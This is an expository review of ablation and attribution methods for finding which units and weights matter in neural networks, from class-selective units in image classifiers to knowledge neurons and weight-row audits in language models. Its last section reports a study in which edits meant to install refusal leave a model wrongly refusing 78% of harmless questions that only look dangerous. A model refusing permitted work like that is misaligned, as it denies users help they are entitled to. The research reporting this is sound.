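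Large networks can lose far more than one unit with only a small drop in performance. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found that removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one block of ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, lowered performance by only about 10%. They attribute this to the residual stream, which carries the results of earlier blocks past the removed layer. Removing units from a single MLP layer of such a model may therefore have only a small effect, even if the experimenter picks exactly the right units.

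Retraining hides even more of the effect of removing units. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, then retrained the network. After one pass through the training data, top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses) was within one point of its original level. Even after repeated removals had left only about 20% of the layer's filters, the network recovered to within four points. Removing units can therefore show that they are necessary to the network as it stands, but it gives little evidence about what the remaining weights could learn to do.

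### Are selective units important?

The longest dispute about ablation concerns units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues measured this with the class selectivity index, which they adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here, *μ<sub>max</sub>* is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ<sub>−max</sub>* is its average activation on all other classes. The index runs from 0, when the unit responds equally to every class, to 1, when it responds to only one. AlexNet's butterfly unit scored 0.92. Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds, so averages of 0.02 and 0 give the same index of 1 as averages of 20 and 0.

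Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more to a network by removing units one at a time and comparing each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in error on test images. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing more selective units tended to increase error less. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

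The −0.428 correlation partly reflects the units' depth in the network. Selectivity rises with depth in these networks, while removing units from early layers does more damage, so pooling all layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Separate analyses of each layer showed that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, while the later ones showed no relationship.

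Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In their scene-classifying AlexNet, removing a unit in the last convolutional layer that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and this worst loss tended to be larger for more selective units.

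Judging the damage by the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates it, because with 200 test images per class, some class will do worse by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed a random mixture of units by rotating the layer's activations at random, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed real units. Chance could exaggerate both results in the same way, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

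They also removed units in groups, each time adding whichever unit hurt accuracy on a chosen class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made a negligible difference. They chose the units and measured the drop on the same validation images, so part of the drop may come from quirks of those images, but hardly enough to explain a difference this large.

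Units could be assigned to classes without removing each one if a unit's other properties predicted which class its removal would hurt most. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and tested it on two others that started from different random weights. The classifier picked the worst-hit class correctly 38.1% of the time using each unit's selectivity for every class, and 38.7% of the time using scores for how well the unit matched each visual concept. Both results are far better than guessing among 365 classes, but the classifier was still wrong for most units.

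### Training networks without selective units

Ablation can't establish whether a network needed selective units in the first place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes this point in a wider critique of methods that rely on intuition. One of its examples is a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, which became well known because it seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative. A later study removed the neuron and found minimal effect on the model's ability to detect sentiment.

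In a companion experiment, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here *μ<sub>SI</sub>* is the selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer was exempt, since its units have to be selective.

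| Network and data | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

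Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the weakest setting lowered ResNet-18's accuracy significantly, and a strong one (α = 5) reduced it to about 25%.

The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective linear combination of units. Overall, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the penalty had not simply rotated the same representation. But in the last two convolutional layers, they remained about as selective as before, so class information was still available there from groups of units.

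These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images with few selective units, and sometimes does better that way. They don't show whether an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, depends on the selective units it has, which is what matters for assigning units to classes. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit suggests that it may.

### Depth and strength

Two later studies explain much of the remaining disagreement. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed units from ResNet-50 networks in order of selectivity and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. Random removal did more damage in the early and intermediate parts of the network, while removing the most selective units did more damage in the last part. This is consistent with both earlier findings, since Zhou and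 colleagues' examples of bed and waterfall units come from a late layer and Morcos and colleagues' negative correlation came mostly from early ones.

Selective units in the earlier layers may be left over from the start of training. Selectivity in those layers rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and soon declined, and removing selective units did more damage during that phase than later. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but penalising it from epoch 5 onwards made little difference. An early-layer unit can therefore be clearly selective for a class even though the finished network hardly uses that selectivity.

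How strongly units respond to a class also affects how much the class suffers when they are removed. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and average activation. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its answers. In all four image classifiers they tested, removing the units that were both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, removing this group pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. Removing many other selective groups had almost no effect, even when a simple classifier could identify the class very accurately from their activations.

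The comparison between groups controls for the number of units, but silencing very active units is a bigger intervention than silencing less active ones. Part of the effect of strength may come from the size of the intervention rather than from what the units encode.

### Ski resorts in full

Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much the network's accuracy on ski resorts dropped. They therefore chose units by the damage their removal did to the class, rather than by selectivity. They ranked the units on training images and made the final measurements on held-out images.

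As reported earlier, removing the top 20 units lowered balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between the network's hit rate and its false-alarm rate is twice the distance between balanced accuracy and 50%. This gap was about 63 percentage points in the intact network, 28 without the top 4 units, 7 without the top 20, and 55 with only those 20 left in the layer.

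Ski resorts are typical of the 365 classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, that class's balanced accuracy fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units improved accuracy.

The damage was less specific to ski resorts than it appears from the 0.7-point drop in overall accuracy. Even if the network had stopped recognising ski resorts completely, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.27 points, so more than half of the drop must have come from other classes. If ten classes shared the rest equally, each would have lost more than 10 points.

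This fits Bau and colleagues' finding that units that detect a clear concept, such as snow or trees, tend to be important to many classes. The units that are easiest to label are therefore among the worst to remove when the goal is to delete a single class.

The researchers compared the top 20 units with the least important ones, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison with random units. Zhou and colleagues' result with random units in AlexNet makes it unlikely that removing 20 random units would have done the same damage. Further support comes from adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activation changed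 most were those that ablation had identified as important to either the original class or the false one.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by the damage their removal caused, then labelled them. They also did the reverse, choosing units by their labels and then observing what removing them did. For this they used a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on photographs of churches. A GAN turns random numbers into realistic pictures.

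One study of an image-generating network ranked the 512 units of one layer by how well each matched the trees in the generated pictures, then set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had stood in front of one, the network filled in the walls and windows behind it. The top-ranked units therefore cause trees to appear, and removing them did little visible harm elsewhere. But almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

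Forcing 20 door units to a high activation added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited its position, but almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. Activating these units is therefore enough to produce a door only if the rest of the network represents a place where a door could be.

### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

Selecting units by activity remains common in 2026, partly because it is cheap. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied it to an audio model that had learned from unlabelled recordings. For each of its 36,864 neurons, they calculated the proportion of clips in each class that activated the neuron, and rescaled these proportions to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy

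$$-\sum_c \tilde{P}_c \log \tilde{P}_c$$

where *P̃<sub>c</sub>* is the rescaled proportion for class *c*. A neuron that responds to only one of ten music genres scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.69, and one that responds equally to all ten scores 2.30. The researchers kept neurons with very low entropy that also activated on a large share of a class's clips. This resembles the combination of selectivity and strength that Hayne and colleagues had found to matter.

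They then used a set of emotional speech recordings and set to zero the 22 neurons that anger and happiness shared. The model got worse at recognising both emotions, while the other classes changed only slightly. Setting 22 random neurons to zero had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

The same test on music gave weaker support. Classical music and jazz shared 26 neurons, and the model recognised both genres perfectly before these were removed. Kawamura and colleagues report that removing them improved recognition of country and pop, which they attribute to the model having relied on these neurons too much. Removing the same number of random neurons changed nothing. This suggests that the 26 neurons influence the classification, but a gain for country and pop is not evidence that classical music and jazz need them. The random neurons may also have been a weak control, because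 many may have been nearly inactive on these clips.

### Choosing units by contribution

Melander and colleagues compared choosing units by activation with choosing them by contribution, an estimate of how much each unit's activation raises or lowers the network's output. They computed contributions for every image and used a small auxiliary network to find groups of units that tend to contribute together. For each class, they removed the strongest units from the group most closely associated with that class. They repeated this with groups based on activations, and each time measured the damage to the class itself and to another class chosen at random.

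When channels in ResNet-50 were grouped by contribution, removing fewer of them was enough to stop the network from recognizing the target class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on "black widow", with little effect on other classes.

The vision transformer ViT-B was harder to control, but contributions again worked better than activations:

- In the residual stream, removing contribution-based groups hurt the target class more than the other class, especially in late blocks. Groups based on activations did the reverse in the deeper half of the network, where they hurt the other class more.
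- In the MLP blocks, the effects were smaller because removing the whole block costs only about 10%. Contributions were more specific in the blocks leading up to the tenth, where both methods approached that limit. In the last block, neither did better than the baseline.
- In the attention layers, contribution-based groups achieved roughly half of the maximum possible effect in the last few blocks, while activation-based groups achieved almost none.

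Each of the six trials per layer used ten target classes and ten images per class, so the results are better evidence for which of the two methods ranks higher than for the size of the effects. The most striking result is the reversal in the residual stream, where the coordinates most active for a class can apparently work against it. Melander and colleagues compare these coordinates to inhibitory neurons in the brain, which can carry information about a feature while suppressing it.

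### Neurons that respond to noise

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tested selectivity by repairing activations instead of removing them. They studied SARMAE, a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of a radar image, and found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, the grainy noise in such images, even when most of the image was hidden.

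They gave the model a noisy image and replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from a clean version of the same scene. This is resampled replacement with a carefully chosen donor. The score was the correlation *r* between the reconstruction and the true scene, and recovery was the share of the loss that the replacement undid:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r_{\text{restored}} - r_{\text{noisy}}}{r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{noisy}}}$$

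Restoring the 36 speckle-selective neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse (a recovery of −2.5%). Restoring 64 other neurons, about 2% of the first MLP layer, gave a recovery of 44.1%. The researchers had chosen these 64 by estimating their effect on the reconstruction, and tested them on new scenes. When they restored the 64 neurons but kept the speckle-selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

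The controls were unusually thorough. Three random sets of 64 neurons from the same layer recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. Clean activations from the right scene recovered 44.4%, while those from a different scene, scaled to make the intervention equally large, gave −20.2%. The improvement therefore depended on both which neurons the researchers changed and what the activations represented. The choice of neurons also mattered in mean ablation on clean images, which lowered the correlation by 0.042 for the 64 neurons and by at most 0.002 for six control sets matched by layer and size of intervention.

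Despite the negative result, the speckle-selective neurons may still be useful if they help later layers discount the noise. In that case, giving them their clean values while the rest of the model still processed a noisy image would remove useful information. But choosing them for repair because they respond to speckle would have been a mistake.

The 64 neurons were also specific to the task. When Singh and Krishna used the same model to classify land cover, restoring the whole first MLP layer recovered 21.9% of the performance lost to speckle, while restoring only the 64 neurons gave no clear improvement.

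## Scoring weights with attribution methods

Removing units one at a time is slow in a large network. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has about 1.4 million weight rows in its attention and MLP blocks, and each removal requires a new run over the test inputs. Testing every pair of rows to catch redundancy would take almost a trillion runs. An attribution score is a faster substitute that estimates how much a unit or weight contributed to an output. A few passes through the network can score all units, and researchers can then limit removal experiments to the units with the highest scores.

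### From weight size to relevance

The simplest score is the average size of the weights in a unit's incoming row:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|$$

This score, called magnitude, uses no data, so it is the same for every class. It is also partly arbitrary, because rescaling ReLU units, as described earlier, changes the score but not the network's output.

Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by deleting weights, multiplies each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on. Summed over a row, the score is

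$$s_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)$$

where RMS is the root mean square of input *x<sub>j</sub>* over a sample of text. A large weight on an input that is almost always zero now gets a low score. But Wanda still ignores everything that happens after the unit. In the three-unit network described earlier, *h3* could get as high a score as *h1*, although its outgoing weight is 0.

Gradient times activation takes the rest of the network into account:

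$$s_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

Here *f* is the output to be explained, such as the "ski resort" logit, and the gradient measures how fast *f* changes when the activation *a<sub>i</sub>* changes slightly. One backward pass computes the gradients for every unit. If *f* depends linearly on *a<sub>i</sub>*, the score equals the amount *f* would lose if the unit were set to zero. Unit *h3* scores 0. Rescaling a unit doesn't change its score, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. The formula also works for single weights, with *W<sub>ij</sub>* in place of *a<sub>i</sub>*. In a ReLU network, the scores of a unit's incoming weights and bias add up to the unit's score, so scoring the unit is equivalent to scoring its weight row.

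The weakness of this score is that *f* is rarely linear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the gradient can be zero at the current activations even though the unit has had a large effect on the way there. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *a′* (often all zeros) to the actual activations *a*:

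$$s_i = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(a' + t\,(a-a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\,dt$$

The scores always add up to *f(a)* − *f(a′)*, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues devised the method for inputs such as pixels, but it works equally well for the units of a hidden layer. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, and each point requires a backward pass.

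Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. It treats the logit as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each unit supplied, then repeats this for the next layer down:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j W_{kj}}{\sum_i a_i W_{ki} + b_k}\,R_k$$

Suppose unit *k* has a relevance of 8 and receives an input of 3 from one unit and 1 from another. The two units then receive relevances of 6 and 2. The scores become very large when the total input, which is the denominator, is close to zero, so a common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to it.

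*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that plain LRP reduces to gradient times activation in ReLU networks. Most transformers need special LRP rules because they don't use ReLU and they multiply activations by each other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version named RelP. During the backward pass, RelP treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants, and halves the gradient wherever two activations are multiplied. The score is this modified gradient times the activation.

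### Two units that can replace each other

A small example with known behaviour makes it easier to see what these numbers mean. Let the output depend on two units as

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

and let both activations be 1. The output rises with *a<sub>1</sub>* + *a<sub>2</sub>* until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Either unit alone is therefore enough, as in the OR gates described earlier.

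| Measurement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Plain LRP | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing this unit alone | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 (jointly) | 1 (jointly) |

The gradient is 0 because the sum is 2, where a small change in either unit has no effect on the output. The network still depends on the units, since removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Plain LRP also gives 0, because the ReLU outputs zero here and the constant 1 receives all the relevance.

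Integrated gradients does detect the pair. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each unit is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so each unit scores 0.5. The scores sum to the joint loss of 1, but removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. The method divides the joint effect equally because the units are interchangeable. It would give the same scores for *f* = (*a<sub>1</sub>* + *a<sub>2</sub>*)/2, where removing either unit lowers the output by 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore can't distinguish two units that back each other up from two that each contribute half the output.

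It can also give a score of zero to a unit that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(*a<sub>1</sub>*, *a<sub>2</sub>*) with *a<sub>1</sub>* = 1 and *a<sub>2</sub>* = 3. Along the line from zero, *a<sub>1</sub>* is always smaller, so it gets the entire score of 1 and *a<sub>2</sub>* gets 0, even though setting *a<sub>2</sub>* to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A different method averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on and gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

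The choice of baseline matters just as much. If both units are active on half of all inputs, their average activation is 0.5. With this average as the baseline, the output is already 1 at the start of the line and never changes, so both scores drop from 0.5 to 0. Choosing a baseline is similar to choosing between zero ablation and mean ablation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the scores. It cites a comparison of six methods that score input features, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

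LRP scores can also depend on how a network carries out a computation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gives an example of two networks that compute the same function but have different LRP scores for their inputs. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both networks. Since training could produce either network, part of such an LRP score reflects which one it happened to produce.

### From important to important for one class

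A unit that detects edges contributes to almost every class, so it will probably rank high for "ski resort" and for "beach". To find units that matter to one class in particular, researchers compare scores on inputs from that class with scores on other inputs:

$$C_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{target}}[s_i(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{other}}[s_i(x)]$$

Suppose an edge unit contributes 5.0 on average to the correct logit for pictures of ski resorts and 4.9 for other pictures, while a snow unit contributes 2.0 and 0.3. The edge unit scores higher on ski resorts, but the snow unit has the larger contrast between ski resorts and other pictures (1.7 versus 0.1).

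Another way is to define *f* as the difference between two logits, so that a unit that raises both equally scores 0. Arora and colleagues also contrast inputs, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The activations on one sentence serve as the baseline for the other, so a unit that responds identically to both also scores 0.

The ranking depends partly on the comparison inputs. A unit that detects snow ranks high for ski resorts if the comparison images show beaches, but not if they show snowy mountains without ski lifts. The contrast also removes, by design, units that the class shares with others, so a unit that detects edges drops out of the ranking even if the network couldn't recognise a ski resort without it.

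Weight magnitude doesn't change with the input, so it can't be used to contrast inputs. Comparing activations across inputs may be useful even without gradients. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), a study of image captions, found that differences in activation were crucial for identifying neurons tied to a specific piece of knowledge. But these differences only show what the neurons respond to, which limits any label based on them.

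### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of these scores on a language model is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). Dai, Dong and colleagues gave BERT factual sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and looked for the hidden MLP units responsible for the probability of the right word. For each of BERT's 36,864 hidden MLP units, they raised the activation from 0 to its actual value and integrated the gradient of that probability.

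They scored neurons on about nine differently worded prompts per fact, assuming that neurons for the fact would appear every time, while neurons for grammar or particular words would not. For each prompt, they kept neurons with at least 20% of the highest score, then kept only those shared by about 70% of the prompts. They adjusted the 70% threshold for each type of fact until its facts had two to five neurons on average, so these groups are small partly because of the procedure.

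For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with activation instead of the attribution score. They covered 27,738 facts of 34 types, such as capitals and birthplaces.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
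| Change in the right word's probability, neurons set to 0 | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the right word's probability, activations doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

The neurons chosen by attribution clearly influence the answer. They were also more active on web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact (0.49 on average) than on texts that mentioned only its subject (0.02). However, the comparison group was weak because its neurons were almost as active on random texts as on texts about the fact, so they probably respond to nearly everything. A 29% drop in the answer's probability also often doesn't change the answer. For example, a probability of 60% would fall to 43%, which may still be the highest.

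The formula could also miss a fact that BERT stores in two interchangeable neurons. As Dai and colleagues write it, only one neuron changes while all others keep their actual values. The integral of the gradient along this path equals the difference in probability between the path's two ends, so the score is the probability lost by removing that neuron alone. In the two-unit example, both units would score 0 instead of 0.5.

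In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that neurons found by attribution encode shallow patterns of word use rather than knowledge. They applied the same search to a grammatical rule, the agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the following noun, and found neurons for it as readily as for facts. One BERT neuron appeared in the results for every word pair with "these" or "those", and another appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that".

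Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which weren't used to find the neuron. It also made "scattered" less likely. English grammar allows "scattered rioting", so the neuron can't represent the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, since "scattered" usually comes before a plural.

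Switching off the neurons had only a small effect on BERT's choices. It reversed the preference for the correct form in at most 5.2% of cases in the four sets of sentences for which Niu and colleagues report this measure. They also cite tests by other researchers in which editing knowledge neurons changed a fact as intended in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

Whether word statistics count as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined, and the answer doesn't affect the evidence that these neurons influence the output. The "scattered" result matters more for assigning features to neurons, because removing a neuron labelled "plural" would also affect words that tend to appear near plurals. The effect on choices may be small because the neurons play only a minor role, or because other neurons take over when these are removed.

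### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Two to five neurons may have been too few. Arora and colleagues studied a similar rule, subject-verb agreement, in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for a circuit, a small subset of the network responsible for a task, using incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

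Let *m* be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The researchers set every unit outside the circuit *C* to its average activation and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the intact model and ∅ the model with all the units under study set to their averages. A value of 1 means that the circuit is sufficient. They then did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving the other units alone. The same fraction should now be 0, which means that the circuit is necessary.

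Both values were almost perfect for a circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 hidden MLP units, counting the same unit at two different words as two units. Circuits built from coordinates of the MLP blocks' output, where no activation function acts on each coordinate, had to be about 100 times as large. This is what Elhage and colleagues' idea of a privileged basis would predict.

Circuit size also depended on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, circuits of ordinary neurons had to be larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. With RelP, which needed one backward pass instead of ten, the difference disappeared. Many researchers had considered sparse autoencoder features indispensable because single neurons seemed too polysemantic (responsive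 to several unrelated things), but the features weren't necessary, at least for this task.

Arora and colleagues also asked an instruction-following version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used the scores to identify 257 neurons, picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions made sense, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or reversing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

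The neurons in a sparse circuit can also have other functions. The agreement tests measured only the choice of verb, so they are good evidence that the 200 neurons are necessary and sufficient for that choice, but they don't show that removing them would leave the model's other abilities intact.

### An audit of seven scoring methods

Most researchers who work with attribution scores use one or two of them and assume that the ranking is right. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of ranking weight rows on five language models: random order, magnitude, Wanda, mean activation, LRP, integrated gradients, and a consensus that averages the ranks from the last two. They computed the scores on 128 short samples of Wikipedia text and ranked all the rows of each model together.

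They then set 30% of the rows to zero, either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked, and measured perplexity on new text. A model that always hesitates between ten equally likely next tokens has a perplexity of 10, and the intact Llama-3.1-8B scores 10.6. If a ranking is right, removing its lowest rows should do little damage and removing its highest rows a lot. The gap between the two perplexities summarises this:

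$$\text{gap} = \text{PPL}_{\text{highest removed}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{lowest removed}}$$

Both removals put the network into states that did not occur in training, but they remove the same number of rows. The researchers also checked how repeatable each ranking was by correlating the ranking from all 128 samples with one from 8 of them.

| Ranking method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Repeatability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
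|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not applicable | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | not applicable | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

Wanda's ranking is almost perfectly repeatable, yet removing the rows it ranks as least important destroys the model. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 360,083 is worse than guessing blindly among all of them. LRP is the least repeatable of the five methods that use data, but its lowest-ranked rows are far safer to remove. The explanation for Wanda's repeatability is simple: the weights are the same in both rankings, and the typical size of an activation hardly depends on which texts go into the sample. A score can be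 stable because it measures something stable that has little to do with importance. (This concerns one trained network, and comparing separately trained ones is a harder test.)

The gap is less informative than the two perplexities behind it. Both removals ruined the model when Wanda ranked the rows, yet its gap of 615,995 looks like a clear success. Smaller removals separate the methods better. Without the lowest-ranked 5% of rows, perplexity was 13 for integrated gradients and about 78,000 for Wanda. Without the highest-ranked 5%, it was about 653,000 for integrated gradients and 38,000 for Wanda, so removing the rows Wanda ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest.

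The audit isn't an entirely fair test of Wanda, which was designed to score individual weights. Eswar and colleagues summed these scores over whole rows and compared rows from different parts of the model, whose weights may differ in typical size for reasons unrelated to importance. The result is evidence against using Wanda to assign importance to rows, but it provides little evidence of how well Wanda selects single weights to delete.

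LRP's figure of 830 also needs qualification. The intact model averaged 67% on eight standard tests, which ranged from grade-school science questions to predicting the last word of a passage. Removing the 30% of rows that LRP scored lowest reduced the average to 29%, and removing random rows reduced it to 32%. By this measure, LRP did no better than random selection at a removal of this size. Integrated gradients (38%) and the consensus (39%) did slightly better.

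As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as LRP had, but chose them at random within the layer. Perplexity in Llama rose to 459, compared with 830 when LRP chose the rows. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 649 and 724. LRP's advantage over fully random removal therefore came from choosing the right layers, and its choice of rows within them was slightly worse than chance. The same control for integrated gradients raised perplexity to 1,301 in Llama and 3,239 in Qwen, compared with 98 and 229 when the method chose the rows, so integrated gradients did identify dispensable rows within layers.

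Removing only the rows that both methods scored in their lowest 30% left Llama's perplexity almost unchanged at 10.7, though this set is smaller than either method's own lowest 30%.

### Installing refusal by deleting rows

Low perplexity only requires general language ability, so Eswar and colleagues also tested whether the scores can find rows responsible for a specific behaviour. They tried to make models refuse harmful requests by deleting the rows that promote compliance. They computed the scores for the difference between the logits of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure".

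They built the ranking from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests:

1. Score every row on each request, and keep only the scores that push the model towards complying.
2. Average these over the harmful requests and convert them to percentile ranks within each layer. Do the same for the harmless requests.
3. Subtract the harmless ranks from the harmful ones. This is the contrast described above.
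4. Subtract a penalty for rows that matter to language in general, and delete the rows with the highest remaining score.

In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for hateful requests rose from 49% to 82% with LRP and 84% with integrated gradients. The refusal rate for the matching harmless requests stayed below 2%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of penalty and number of rows and reported the one with the most refusals among those that met their limits on side effects.

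This time, the choice of rows within layers clearly mattered. When the researchers rescored LRP's edit alongside three random sets with the same number of rows per layer, LRP reached 81% and the random sets averaged 27%. For requests about crime, the figures were 93% and 26%. By contrast, deleting the rows chosen by mean activation made the model refuse hateful requests less often, in only 12% of cases.

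The edits harm other behavior, and Eswar and colleagues call them specific only in the sense that deleting random rows does not reproduce their effects. After the LRP edit for hateful requests, the model wrongly refused 78% of a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, up from about 30%. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 51% to 29%. For medical and legal requests, the LRP edits required deleting 10% of all rows, which reduced mathematics accuracy to zero.

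Deleting the rows ranked highest by LRP or by integrated gradients produced similar refusal rates, although the rows were largely different. In every model and for every type of request, only 3% to 6% of the rows that appeared in at least one method's top 1% appeared in both. For two random lists of that size, the overlap would be about 0.5%. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that deleting either set is enough to make the model refuse, not that either set is the only part of the model that determines whether it complies.

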